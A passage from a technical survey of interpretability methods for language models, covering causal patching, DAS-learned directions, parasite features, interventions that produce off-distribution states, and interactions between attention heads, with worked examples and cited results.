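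As a control, the researchers retrained the map to produce shifts other than ten. With a shift of three, patching from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change 91 to 88. Every shift from one to nine worked in at least 96.6% of tests. Nobody believes that Llama subtracts three when a carry is missing, so a high score for ten is poor evidence that it subtracts ten. The control doesn't refute the carry hypothesis, though, because a flexible map might pass the test for a real variable as well as for all nine false ones. The survey of the plane is better evidence against this site.

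Sutter and colleagues also removed the plane from the state. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes of the same size. The model evidently doesn't need this plane to add. But this is weak evidence that the model never uses the plane because, as they point out, language models can compensate for a missing component. Another part of the same state might also hold the carry, or the model might already have used the carry by layer 20, leaving a trace that still separates the sums but no longer affects the answer. The last possibility fits the earlier finding that the tens digit of the answer seems to be present at the last token by the middle layers.

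Given these possibilities, Llama could still have a real carry somewhere, and perhaps even a spare copy in this plane. The successful patch doesn't test this, because it changes the answer by pushing the state in a direction that ordinary carries don't.

### Gender and verb number

The same researchers built a task where they could be more confident that the proposed variable was false. In English, "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both take "is", but their algorithm gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one. They trained maps to make Pythia-1B, a model that handles ordinary agreement well, behave as if gender controlled the verb.

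The flexible map succeeded, and the results at layer 4, the best layer, looked much like those for addition. Masculine and feminine subjects separated along one diagonal, and the model's preference for singular or plural verbs changed along the other. All the subjects were singular and lay in the singular region.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on subject-verb agreement in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". States for singular and plural subjects clustered in the regions that favour the matching verb forms. Moving a state from one cluster to the other therefore changes the verb, which didn't happen with gender or the carry.

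Sutter and colleagues emphasize that the separating and steering directions are at right angles in the parasitic cases but not in the faithful one. The positions of the clusters seem more informative than the angle, because a linear map can change the angle without changing whether moving an input into the other cluster alters the output.

The map's flexibility is only part of the cause. A researcher who allows only rotations may still find a parasite, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation linking gender to verb number shifted the odds between the two verb forms by a factor of about 13 at its best layer, compared with 12 for the flexible map. In Qwen2-1.5B, the factors were about 8 for the rotation and 17 for the flexible map.

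Testing on new vocabulary doesn't reveal the problem either. In another constructed task, Llama read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment. The researchers trained a map to make the topic control the judgement, so that entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. On sentences whose nouns and adjectives were absent from the training data, patching raised the probability of the intended label relative to the other label by a factor of 37. In the indirect object task, testing on new names had revealed the problem in maps trained on a model with random weights. Here, the model already has a direction that distinguishes food from entertainment, and the map can use it for words that weren't in its training data.

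### When two directions count as unrelated

The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, a term Sutter and colleagues acknowledge using informally. They say either of two conditions should usually establish independence. The first is that the directions concern unrelated concepts, which a competent model should process separately. The second is that moving along the separating direction does not shift the steering threshold.

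The first condition is reasonable for gender and verb number but can't apply to addition, because a carry raises the answer by ten. The argument about the carry therefore depends on the second condition, which the survey tested in only one plane, at one layer and one token. The two directions could still interact through coordinates outside that plane. Sutter and colleagues note that a model might have ways to offset such interactions in normal operation.

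To show what certainty would require, they imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The copy behaves exactly like the original, and one can prove from its weights that the neuron affects nothing. A map could still combine this neuron with the direction for verb number and make gender appear to control the verb. The model normally uses the direction for verb number, unlike the dormant direction in the three-unit network. In Llama, the separating direction is connected to later layers, so no such proof is available.

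Anyone who ran the gender algorithm without patching would see that it was wrong, because the model writes "is" after "woman". This check can't rule out the carry algorithm, which gives the same answers as Llama on nearly every sum. Sutter and colleagues consider parasites harmless in tasks that no one would take seriously, but a problem when the proposed algorithm is plausible.

The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that this map located Llama's carry in layer 20, but it doesn't show that Llama has no carry. The researchers leave open the possibility that the model stores one non-linearly.

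### States that no input produces

The patched sums are one case of an intervention creating a state that the network never reaches on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study such cases in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. These states are hard to avoid. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of the rightmost point into the topmost point gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on language models, including a version of DAS, and found that all three shifted states away from their natural distribution.

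Many such shifts are harmless. If later layers don't use the unnatural part of a state, it can't affect a claim about the output. If they depend only on the sign of some quantity, an unnatural size makes no difference.

A shift can do harm if it activates a pathway that is silent on real inputs. Grant and colleagues give a small example with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network reports class A if the units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural states:

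| State | Hidden units | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the average difference between the classes | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | A |

The average difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state changes the class to A, as intended, but only by switching on the third unit, which no natural state does. This is not visible in the output. In an extended version of the network, the same patched state gives a third class, C, in some contexts, so an intervention that looks correct in one setting may fail in another.

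One proposed safeguard is to move the patched state to the nearest point between natural states of the intended class. In this example, that removes the effect. But the nearest point is the average of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't classify as A either. The safeguard can therefore reject a patch even when the problem comes from averaging the states of a class.

Sutter and colleagues regard parasites as one kind of harmful shift, but the network may normally use the steering direction, so the patched state can look natural. For example, if the state for a sentence about a man is pushed towards plural verbs, it may end up close to the states for sentences with plural subjects, and comparing it with all natural states might reveal nothing unusual. The relevant comparison is with states from inputs that match the intended result in every variable, here sentences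 with a singular, feminine subject.

Grant and colleagues use this kind of comparison during training by adding a penalty to DAS for the distance between each patched state and the average natural state with the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, maps trained with a version of the penalty also transferred better to classes left out of training.

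For the carry, such a penalty should pull patched states towards real sums without a carry. The survey of the plane found no change in the answer there, so the parasite would probably lose most of its accuracy. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller shift doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. They also stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being made. The result in layer 20 still supports the claim that an experimenter can change Llama's sums by ten by intervening at that site.

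### Other evidence on how models add

The carry digit may be the wrong variable to look for. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model's final-layer states varied smoothly with the *carry potential*, their term for the total of the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column. The correct carry is the whole-number part of this value. The model's errors were mostly off by one and occurred where the potential was close to a whole number.

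In the example that began this section, the potential at the tens column is 1.1 for 27 + 64, 0.9 for 18 + 11, and 0.2 for 11 + 71. Only the first sum produces a carry, but the potential for 18 + 11 is much closer to that for 27 + 64 than to that for 11 + 71. If Llama represented sums this way, a two-valued variable would group together states that the model represents differently, and sums on either side of the threshold would be hard to separate along the potential's direction. That might help explain why rotations fail. But the evidence comes mainly from probes and two-dimensional projections, and Qwen processes numbers digit by digit, whereas Llama processes each two-digit number as one token.

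Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found the same gap between reading a carry and controlling it in another model, Olmo-3-7B. Trained probes could read carries from the model's states at every layer, but pushing the states along the probes' directions did not change the carries correctly. Dalton then used a version of DAS on 64 pairs of sums in which swapping one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. The model gave the complete predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at an early stage of post-training and 12.5% at the final stage. Replacing the entire layer-27 states of the eight tokens just before the relevant column never worked.

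Dalton points out that these failures might occur because the model spreads the carry over many places or stores it non-linearly, because the experiments used the wrong sites or poorly trained maps, or because the model doesn't use a carry of the assumed kind. The low scores in Olmo therefore leave the question about as open as the high score in Llama does.

Smaller networks could help to test the methods themselves. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two four-layer transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. One had no constraint on its attention, which is scattered widely. The other had a penalty that favoured fewer attention links. Its first layer attends to the digits to be added, and its second attends to the carry only when the sum has one. Attention patterns alone don't prove that the second network uses a carry, but they suggest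 where to intervene, so this network would be a good test of whether a method can distinguish a real carry from a parasite.

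## Learned directions that change the output more than the whole state does

In published scores, patching a single learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state, even though whole-state patching copies everything at the site. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of choosing a direction to patch in the Pythia models, on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, the base sentence "The author near the senators" calls for "is" and the source sentence "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". The score is the logarithm of the factor by which a patch multiplies the odds of the source's word over the base's word. In the model with 31 million parameters, DAS averaged 5.82, a factor of about 340, and whole-state patching averaged 2.44, a factor of about 11. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated that DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as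 whole-state patching, depending on the model's size.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a similar result for sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They used DAS to find a direction in Pythia-1.4b that separates positive from negative film reviews. Patching along it moved the logit difference by 109.8% of the gap between the two reviews, while copying the whole state at the same site gives exactly 100%. Four directions found without training on the patched output scored between 62.7% and 73.9%.

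Researchers usually read a larger effect as a sign that a direction isolates the variable more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz asked whether a direction's extra effect over that of the whole state comes from the network or from how DAS chooses the direction.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. A small change v in the state changes the output by about w · v. This first-order approximation ignores any curvature in the network's response.

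Now split Δ into parts at right angles to one another, Δ = v₁ + v₂ + … The dot product distributes over the sum:

w · Δ = w · v₁ + w · v₂ + …

The left side is the effect of patching the whole state, and each term on the right is the effect of patching one part. The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole, so one part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction.

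The three-unit network is linear, so the result is exact there. It has w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (1, 0, 1), and patching the whole state has an effect of w · Δ = 1. The strongest single direction lies halfway between the directions of w and Δ, at about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), and its effect is

½(w · Δ + |w| |Δ|) = (1 + √10)/2 ≈ 2.08

Everything at right angles to it must then have an effect of about −1.08. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the three patches give:

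| Patch | Change to the hidden units | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (4, 0, 4) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Strongest direction | (2, 2.53, 3.26) | (3, 2.53, 4.26) | 9.32 |
| Everything else | (2, −2.53, 0.74) | (3, −2.53, 1.74) | −3.32 |

The second unit accounts for the excess. It is zero on every input, but the strongest direction raises it by 2.53 and the rest of the patch lowers it by the same amount. The negative effect comes only from splitting the patch into these two parts, and the network has no mechanism that works against x.

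Tanyel and Ayvaz use a two-dimensional example to show that a direction with a larger effect can be less faithful to the variable. In it, the variable moves the state along (1, 0) and the output responds to (1, 1). Patching along (1, 0), the variable's own direction, has an effect of 1, the same as patching the whole state. Tilting the patch by 22.5 degrees towards (1, 1) raises the effect to 1.21, although the new direction includes a coordinate that the variable doesn't change.

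The angle θ between w and Δ determines how much more the best direction can change the output than the whole state does. The ratio of the two changes is ½(1 + 1/cos θ). It is 1 when w and Δ point the same way, 2.08 in the three-unit network, where the angle is 72 degrees, and grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

### Where the whole state's effect is known exactly

The effect of patching a whole state inside a transformer depends on the site. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare this effect with the *total effect*, the change in the output when the source input replaces the entire base input. Some sites are *complete cuts*, meaning that the source input can affect the output only through them. All the token positions in a single layer form a complete cut if the two inputs have the same length and line up. The *final state*, the last layer's output at the last position, is also a complete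 cut. After a whole-state patch at a complete cut, the model computes its output from the same states it would have had on the source input, so the patch has exactly the total effect.

The whole state at every layer transmits all of the input's effect, even in the earliest layers, where the model has done almost no processing. So the size of the whole-state effect can't show which layer computes sentiment, or anything else. A learned direction's score may vary from layer to layer, but this can't be because some layers transmit more of the input's effect than others.

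A *partial cut*, such as the state at one word, leaves other paths to the output unpatched. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, the model reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the source prompt has negative words in place of "sweet" and "cherished". Patching the state at only one of these words at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B has about half the total effect, because the other word still carries its original sentiment.

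Patching the whole state at a partial cut can change the output by more than the total effect. In Pythia-410m, patching the states of both words at layer 15 gave 121.7% of the total effect, so a mixture of base and source states moved the output further than the source input did. A learned direction at a partial cut therefore needs to be compared with whole-state patching at the same site, rather than with the total effect.

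The sentiment score of 109.8% comes from a complete cut, because Tigges and colleagues' code patches the direction at every position of a layer. But the excess over 100% is uncertain. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on Pythia-1.4b, they got 114.7%, with a 95% range of 85% to 137% after allowing for the choice of the best layer. Scores for six other models ran from 79% to 199%, and no model's range lay entirely above 100%. Each test used fewer than 30 prompts. The evidence for an excess on CausalGym is much stronger.

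### Changing only the training objective

DAS normally trains a direction with *cross-entropy*, a loss that falls as the patched model gives the source's answer a higher probability. The loss reaches zero only when that probability is 1, which the model seldom reaches even on the real source input. A direction can therefore lower the loss further by changing the output more than patching the whole state does.

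To isolate the influence of the objective, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at the final state of fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started each direction from the same random values whichever objective they used. One alternative to cross-entropy was the squared difference between the patch's effect and the total effect, which penalizes effects that are too large as well as those that are too small.

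In 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of model and task, some single direction exceeded the total effect. Cross-entropy found one that did so in 1,096 of them. The squared error typically ended within about 3% of the total effect. These are the medians for several groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Cross-entropy, as a multiple of the total effect | Squared error, distance from the total effect |
|---|---|---|
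| CausalGym | 2.79 | 2.4% |
| Sentiment templates | 3.35 | 8.4% |
| RAVEL, on facts such as the language of a city | 2.35 | 3.7% |
| Indirect objects, one pair of names | 1.80 | 0.5% |
| Indirect objects, twenty names | 0.16 | 83.1% |

The last row is an exception because a single direction can't exchange many different pairs of names. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS with 16 directions on this task, its effect exceeded the total effect in every model.

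The network determines the maximum effect, which Tanyel and Ayvaz could predict before training a direction. On tasks with two possible answers, the angle between w and the average change in the state had a median of 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the total effect. In the thirteen models that don't cap their logits, the predicted maximum was typically within 2% to 6% of the largest effect they found by searching. Training with cross-entropy typically reached between 76% and 97% of that largest effect, depending on the model.

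The excess persists on new sentences. On new templates for the indirect object task with two names, directions trained with cross-entropy still exceeded the total effect in all 13 models tested. If a patch pushes every sentence's output too far in the same way, that excess carries over to new sentences along with the direction's other effects.

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of an effect, so it can hide the problem. In 317 of the 1,103 combinations where cross-entropy exceeded the total effect, DAS and whole-state patching were both right on every test pair. RAVEL and MIB, the benchmark that includes the carry task, mostly use this kind of score.

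Arora and colleagues had already suspected that much of DAS's lead came from training on the model's outputs. They ran control tasks with arbitrary answers, such as "dog" and "give" in place of "he" and "she". In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), subtracting the control score reduced DAS's score from 9.95 to 2.48, below a linear probe's 3.79.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that CausalGym's released code swaps the token positions of the base and source, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. They fixed this and reran those tasks on the five smallest models. Patching along the difference between the two classes' average states, a direction that is not trained on outputs, then scored 96–98% of what whole-state patching did, up from 58–78%. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching. The theory predicts this pattern, since a patch along the average change in the state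 should have roughly the same effect as patching the whole state.

### Sites where only the learned direction has an effect

Most experiments inside a model patch one word at one layer, so the whole-state effect has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six models with up to a billion parameters, at 18,221 combinations of word and layer that the change in the input could reach. At 16,489 of these combinations, patching the direction learned by DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state, typically by 0.14 of the total effect.

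Patching one word can underestimate its role if another word carries the same information, as in the small model that joins two copies of an input by OR. To account for this, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of patching each site alone and the effect of adding it to a patch at one other site in the same layer, then used whichever was larger on the training data. They call this the site's effect in its *best context*.

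Even with this allowance, DAS changed the output at 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small (the median was 0.04 of the total effect), but a tenth were above 0.43.

A map of such effects can change the explanation of how a model works. In one CausalGym task, "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown" should be followed by "any", but by "some" if "The" replaces "No". Arora and colleagues inferred from DAS that Pythia-1b moves the negation from the opening word to "that", then to the second "has", and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching supports this route. Its effect is largest at the opening word through layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at the second "has" in layers 5 to 8, and at the main verb in later layers.

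From layer 6 onwards, changing the direction DAS learns at the opening word produces 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while changing the whole state there produces at most 0.06 times the total effect. By then, nearly all of the opening word's influence reaches the output through the states at other words, but an analyst who saw only the DAS result could conclude that later layers still depend heavily on the state at the opening word.

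Using the total effect as the target for the squared error doesn't solve the problem inside the network, because most sites transmit only part of that effect. The learned directions still changed the output more than the whole state did, by a median of 0.09 of the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used each site's own whole-state effect as the target, the directions' effects ended close to that value, as one would expect.

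Comparing directions that need no training is more informative. Across all sites outside the indirect object tasks, patching along the average difference between the classes had 0.88 times the summed effect of patching the whole state, patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times, and patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. So the excess depends on the direction itself, and cross-entropy matters because it favours directions like the halfway one.

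### The role of attention

A patch can also change how strongly later positions attend to the patched word. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position and turns the scores into weights, so a large enough rise in one score can make a negligible weight dominant.

Suppose the score depends on one direction in the word's state, and the input moves the state at right angles to that direction. Copying the whole state then leaves the score unchanged, to first order. Patching along a mixture of the two directions raises the score, much as the MLP direction in GPT-2 small changed the output through a direction that the input had not affected. The final position then takes more information from a word that the model would otherwise make little use of.

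Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run. Fixing the weights removed 58% of DAS's summed excess over whole-state patching, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. It also removed 75% of DAS's effect at the 4,300 sites where only DAS had one, and at least 97% at the opening word in the negation example.

These effects resemble the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe, which interventions activate but ordinary inputs don't. Measuring the size of the patch would not reveal them, because a patch along one direction never moves the state further than copying the whole source state would.

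### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, in its best context, with a confidence interval. At a complete cut, this is the total effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and don't count it as further evidence about the site.
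3. If the learned effect is reliably above zero but the whole state's is not, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs of the model per test pair, and the direction can come from any method. For the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and one site in a second sentence, it gives these results, with effects as multiples of the total effect:

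| Site | Whole state | DAS | Ratio | Share of DAS's effect removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 0% |
| Second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | none | 88% |
| "very", layer 12, second sentence | about 0 | 0.49 | none | 12% |

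"Cherished" at layer 10 has a larger DAS effect than "sweet" at layer 8, but a smaller whole-state effect. At the final state, the model computes its answer directly from that position, without attention, so the excess over the whole-state effect comes from the geometry alone. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a direction, since the best context may include a second word that the learned patch leaves unchanged.

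### What the comparison can miss

The additivity result is only approximate in a trained network. It is accurate at the final state, where the first-order estimate of the whole-state effect was typically within 4% of the true value. Inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The three-step check doesn't depend on the approximation, though, because it compares two measured effects.

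A more serious difficulty is that whole-state patching measures only a net effect, so it misses parts of a state that cancel each other out. For example, CausalGym's pairs for subject-verb agreement often change the noun as well as its number, and changing the noun might have counteracted the effect of changing the number. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the number, and DAS exceeded the total effect by about as much as before.

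They also argue that the output receives only the net effect, so a site with no net effect isn't influencing the answer on these inputs. That is true, but it doesn't show that the site plays no part in the computation. If an experimenter disabled one of two parts whose effects cancel, the other would begin to affect the answer. The best context helps only when a single other site is enough to reveal the effect, so it can miss information that the model stores at three or more words.

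Some evidence suggests that parts of a real state can interfere with one another. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that Gemma-3-4B translates well from one language into English but poorly between another pair of languages. They copied the last token's state from the successful prompt into the failing one. At layer 16, this often made the model switch to English. They then used a sparse autoencoder to remove the features specific to each sentence from the copied state. With the reduced state, the output scored 4.6 points higher on text overlap with the correct English translation than with the full state. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features gave worse results.

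One layer later, the reduced state instead scored 3.6 points lower than the full one. This fits their other finding that the sentence's content starts to matter at that layer. Nobody had trained the reduced state to produce a larger effect, so the training objective doesn't always explain why part of a state changes the output more than the whole. The additivity result doesn't cover this experiment, because the features aren't at right angles and the patch overwrites the entire base state. Still, the experiment suggests that removing part of a state can sometimes remove something that obscures a real signal.

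Patching along the wrong direction can also produce an effect of the right size, as with the disputed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-unit network. The same ambiguity arises in the final states of language models. On tasks with two possible answers, the median effect of patching along w was 1.000 times the total effect. Patching along the direction in which the input moves the state has the same effect to first order, but that direction is typically about 80 degrees from w. Training DAS to match the whole-state effect doesn't single out either direction, because both of them, and many others, satisfy that objective.

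## Two attention heads changed separately and together

Most of the effects described so far were measured by changing one site and recording how the output changes. Circuit explanations combine many such effects and assume that each stays the same when something else in the circuit changes. For example, if patching an attention head moves the logit difference by 0.5, they assume the head would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that single-site patching generally can't determine whether this is true, and tests it directly on one connection of the IOI circuit.

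### Recomputing and holding fixed

Let A be an earlier head and B a later head that reads A's output. When an experimenter patches A, there are two options for B:

- **Recompute.** The network runs on as usual, so B's output changes with its input. The result is the total effect of changing A, including whatever passes through B.
- **Hold fixed.** The experimenter overwrites B's output with its value from the unpatched run. The result is the effect that A has by every route except through B.

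Ordinary patching of A lets B recompute, so it shows what the model would output if A had been different. Holding B fixed shows what the model would output if A had been different but B's output had stayed the same. Both are legitimate counterfactuals, and their results can be very different.

A small example shows what patching one head at a time can miss. We summarize the outputs of heads A and B by single numbers, a and b, and suppose B computes b = ma + c, with m = 2 and c = 0. On the clean input, a is 1, so b is 2. The last two columns give the output under two candidate mechanisms.

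| Intervention | a | b | a + b | a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, B recomputes | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A, hold B fixed | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Single-site patching produces only the first three rows, where the mechanisms agree. Patching A moves the state along the line b = 2a, and patching B moves it along the line a = 1. In general, these lines are b = ma + c and a = a₀, where a₀ is the clean value of a. The extra term, (a − a₀)(b − ma − c), is zero on both lines, so adding any multiple of it leaves every single-site result unchanged.

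Once A has changed, changing B affects the output differently in the two mechanisms. With A at its clean value, moving B from 2 to 5 adds 3 to the output in both. With A at 3, the same move adds 3 in the first mechanism (from 5 to 8) but 9 in the second (from −3 to 6).

Holding B fixed whenever A changes exposes this extra term but hides another, (a − 1)(b − 2), which would show up if B were allowed to recompute. Running both experiments still doesn't detect (a − 1)(b − 2a)(b − 2), which is zero in the first four rows and −6 in the last. An experimenter has to patch both heads at once to detect it.

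### Counting the undetectable mechanisms

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single-site patching misses if the output is a cubic polynomial in the heads' values. With two heads, the polynomial is a weighted sum of ten terms: 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Patching one head at a time varies the heads' values along a straight line, where the polynomial becomes a cubic in one variable with four weights. The two lines give eight constraints, but only seven are independent because the lines cross at the clean state.

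That leaves 10 − 7 = 3 dimensions in which mechanisms can differ undetectably. These are the extra term from the example, that term multiplied by a, and that term multiplied by b. With k heads, the k lines through the clean state give 3k + 1 constraints, but the number of possible terms grows much faster.

| Sites | Terms in a cubic | Independent constraints | Undetectable dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
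| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 (30.0%) |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 (50.0%) |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 (62.9%) |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 (71.4%) |

Jointly patching every combination of four values per site would determine the whole cubic. The percentages are fractions of dimensions, not the probability that a real circuit contains an undetectable interaction.

They also assume that B's response to A is a straight line. If A reaches B through a normalization step, the simplest undetectable term has degree five. If A reaches B through a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, polynomial terms of every degree are detectable. An undetectable term would have to be zero everywhere on the curve that B follows, and the softmax curve satisfies no polynomial equation.

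### How visible an interaction would be in trained models

Kadu and colleagues then examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on tasks that included IOI and recalling capitals. In each run, they patched the outputs of two whole attention layers, separately and together. They summarized each output by how far it pointed towards one of the two possible answers.

In these models, B's recomputed values scatter around a line instead of lying exactly on it, so single-site patching could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic mechanisms. But the differences might be too small to notice. To measure their size, the researchers estimated the line from the single-site states alone, without using the model's outputs, and compared the extra term's average squared size on jointly patched and single-site states.

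The ratio was above ten in 171 of the 185 runs, and it exceeded the ratios of 95% of randomly chosen cubic terms in 180 runs. With the simpler product (a − a₀)(b − b₀), which ignores how B responds to A, the ratio was above ten in 144 runs. The median ratio ranged from 22 on one task to almost 4,000 on another in the same model.

These ratios measure how visible an interaction would be if the network had one, but they don't show that it does. Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the data. Many of the runs share prompts, and grouping them by model, task and prompt gives 38 groups. In 28 of those groups, every run passed the threshold.

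The results of such comparisons depend on the range of the patches. In one version, the single-site patches went beyond the values found on real prompts, but the joint patches didn't. With these ranges, joint patching appeared to constrain some mechanism less well than single-site patching in 105 runs. When both kinds of patch had the same range, this happened in nine runs.

### Testing whether an effect carries over

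The direct test adds the two interventions that single-site patching leaves out. For each pair of replacement values, it needs one run with A patched and B held fixed, and one with both patched. The change in B's effect is then

output with both patched − output with A patched and B held fixed − output with B patched + output with neither patched

This quantity is zero when B's effect carries over exactly. In the example, the first mechanism gives 8 − 5 − 6 + 3 = 0 and the second gives 6 + 3 − 6 + 3 = 6. The calculation uses only measured outputs, so it doesn't depend on how anyone summarizes the heads or what kind of polynomial they assume.

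Kadu and colleagues jointly patched pairs of attention heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. They paired each of four S-Inhibition Heads with each of three Name Mover Heads on three prompts, which gave 36 combinations. They excluded five because the output varied little, leaving 31. Each combination had 256 jointly patched states.

Changing the S-Inhibition Head altered the Name Mover Head's effect by a median of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the effect's typical size. Both figures are medians of root mean squares over the 256 states, so the change in a single state can be larger. The largest change within a combination was typically 17.4% of the effect's typical size, and none exceeded about 0.30 logits.

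The rest of the model nearly adds the two heads' outputs, but the test covers only this step. Wang and colleagues found that S-Inhibition Heads work by changing the queries of the Name Mover Heads, and therefore what those heads attend to and copy. Setting the Name Mover Head's output by hand prevents this effect, so the test does not measure it.

In the additive mechanism from the first table, setting B to 5 raises the output by 3 when A is clean. If A changes to 3 and B recomputes to 6, setting B to 5 lowers the output from 9 to 8. The effect of setting B to 5 changes from +3 to −1, even though the two outputs simply add, because B starts from a different value.

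### The replication and the control heads

The researchers next preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. They required the typical change to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range over which the Name Mover Head could move the output. All eight templates met both criteria, with medians of 0.007 to 0.018 logits and 0.52% to 0.88% of the range.

Kadu and colleagues set both limits after seeing the first results, and the limit of 0.10 logits was more than ten times the change they had already found. The relative limit, 1% of the range, was stricter, but the range was typically about 6.5 times the head's usual effect, so this limit was roughly 6.5% of that effect.

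The replication also compared the S-Inhibition Heads with four heads from the first four layers that have no known role in the task. With these control heads, the changes were often too small to distinguish from rounding error, which the researchers measured by rerunning the same interventions in a different order and batch size. The changes exceeded ten times this error in all 281 combinations with S-Inhibition Heads, but in only 111 of 268 with control heads.

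The plan required at least 90% in both groups, so the comparison remains unresolved. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads come from much earlier layers than the S-Inhibition Heads. The registered rule also required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues still describe the result as exploratory.

A cubic polynomial fitted to single-site data did not predict the joint results well enough to replace the extra runs. Its typical error in predicting the change in the Name Mover Head's effect was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no change.

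### Removing a component and restoring it

Interactions also explain why two common kinds of patching can disagree about which heads matter. Both use a clean input, on which the model gives the right answer, and a corrupted input that lacks some of the necessary information. *Noising* removes a component by copying its state from the corrupted run into the clean run, while *denoising* restores it by copying its state from the clean run into the corrupted run.

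Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the difference with two logic gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows how much the output changes for each gate and for simple addition, which *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) discusses alongside the gates.

| Output | Remove A | Remove both | Restore A | Restore both |
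|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A + B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the output requires both components, removing either one destroys it, but restoring only one has no effect because the other is still missing. Restoring components one at a time will therefore miss pairs that need each other. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the output back, but removing one has no effect because the other still works, so removing components one at a time will miss these pairs.

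Restoring can also make a late component look sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron brings back "Prize" because its clean state already reflects both words, but the head is still needed to produce that state.

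Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect of removing a component equals the effect of restoring it plus an *interaction*:

interaction = clean output − output after restoring − output after removing + corrupted output

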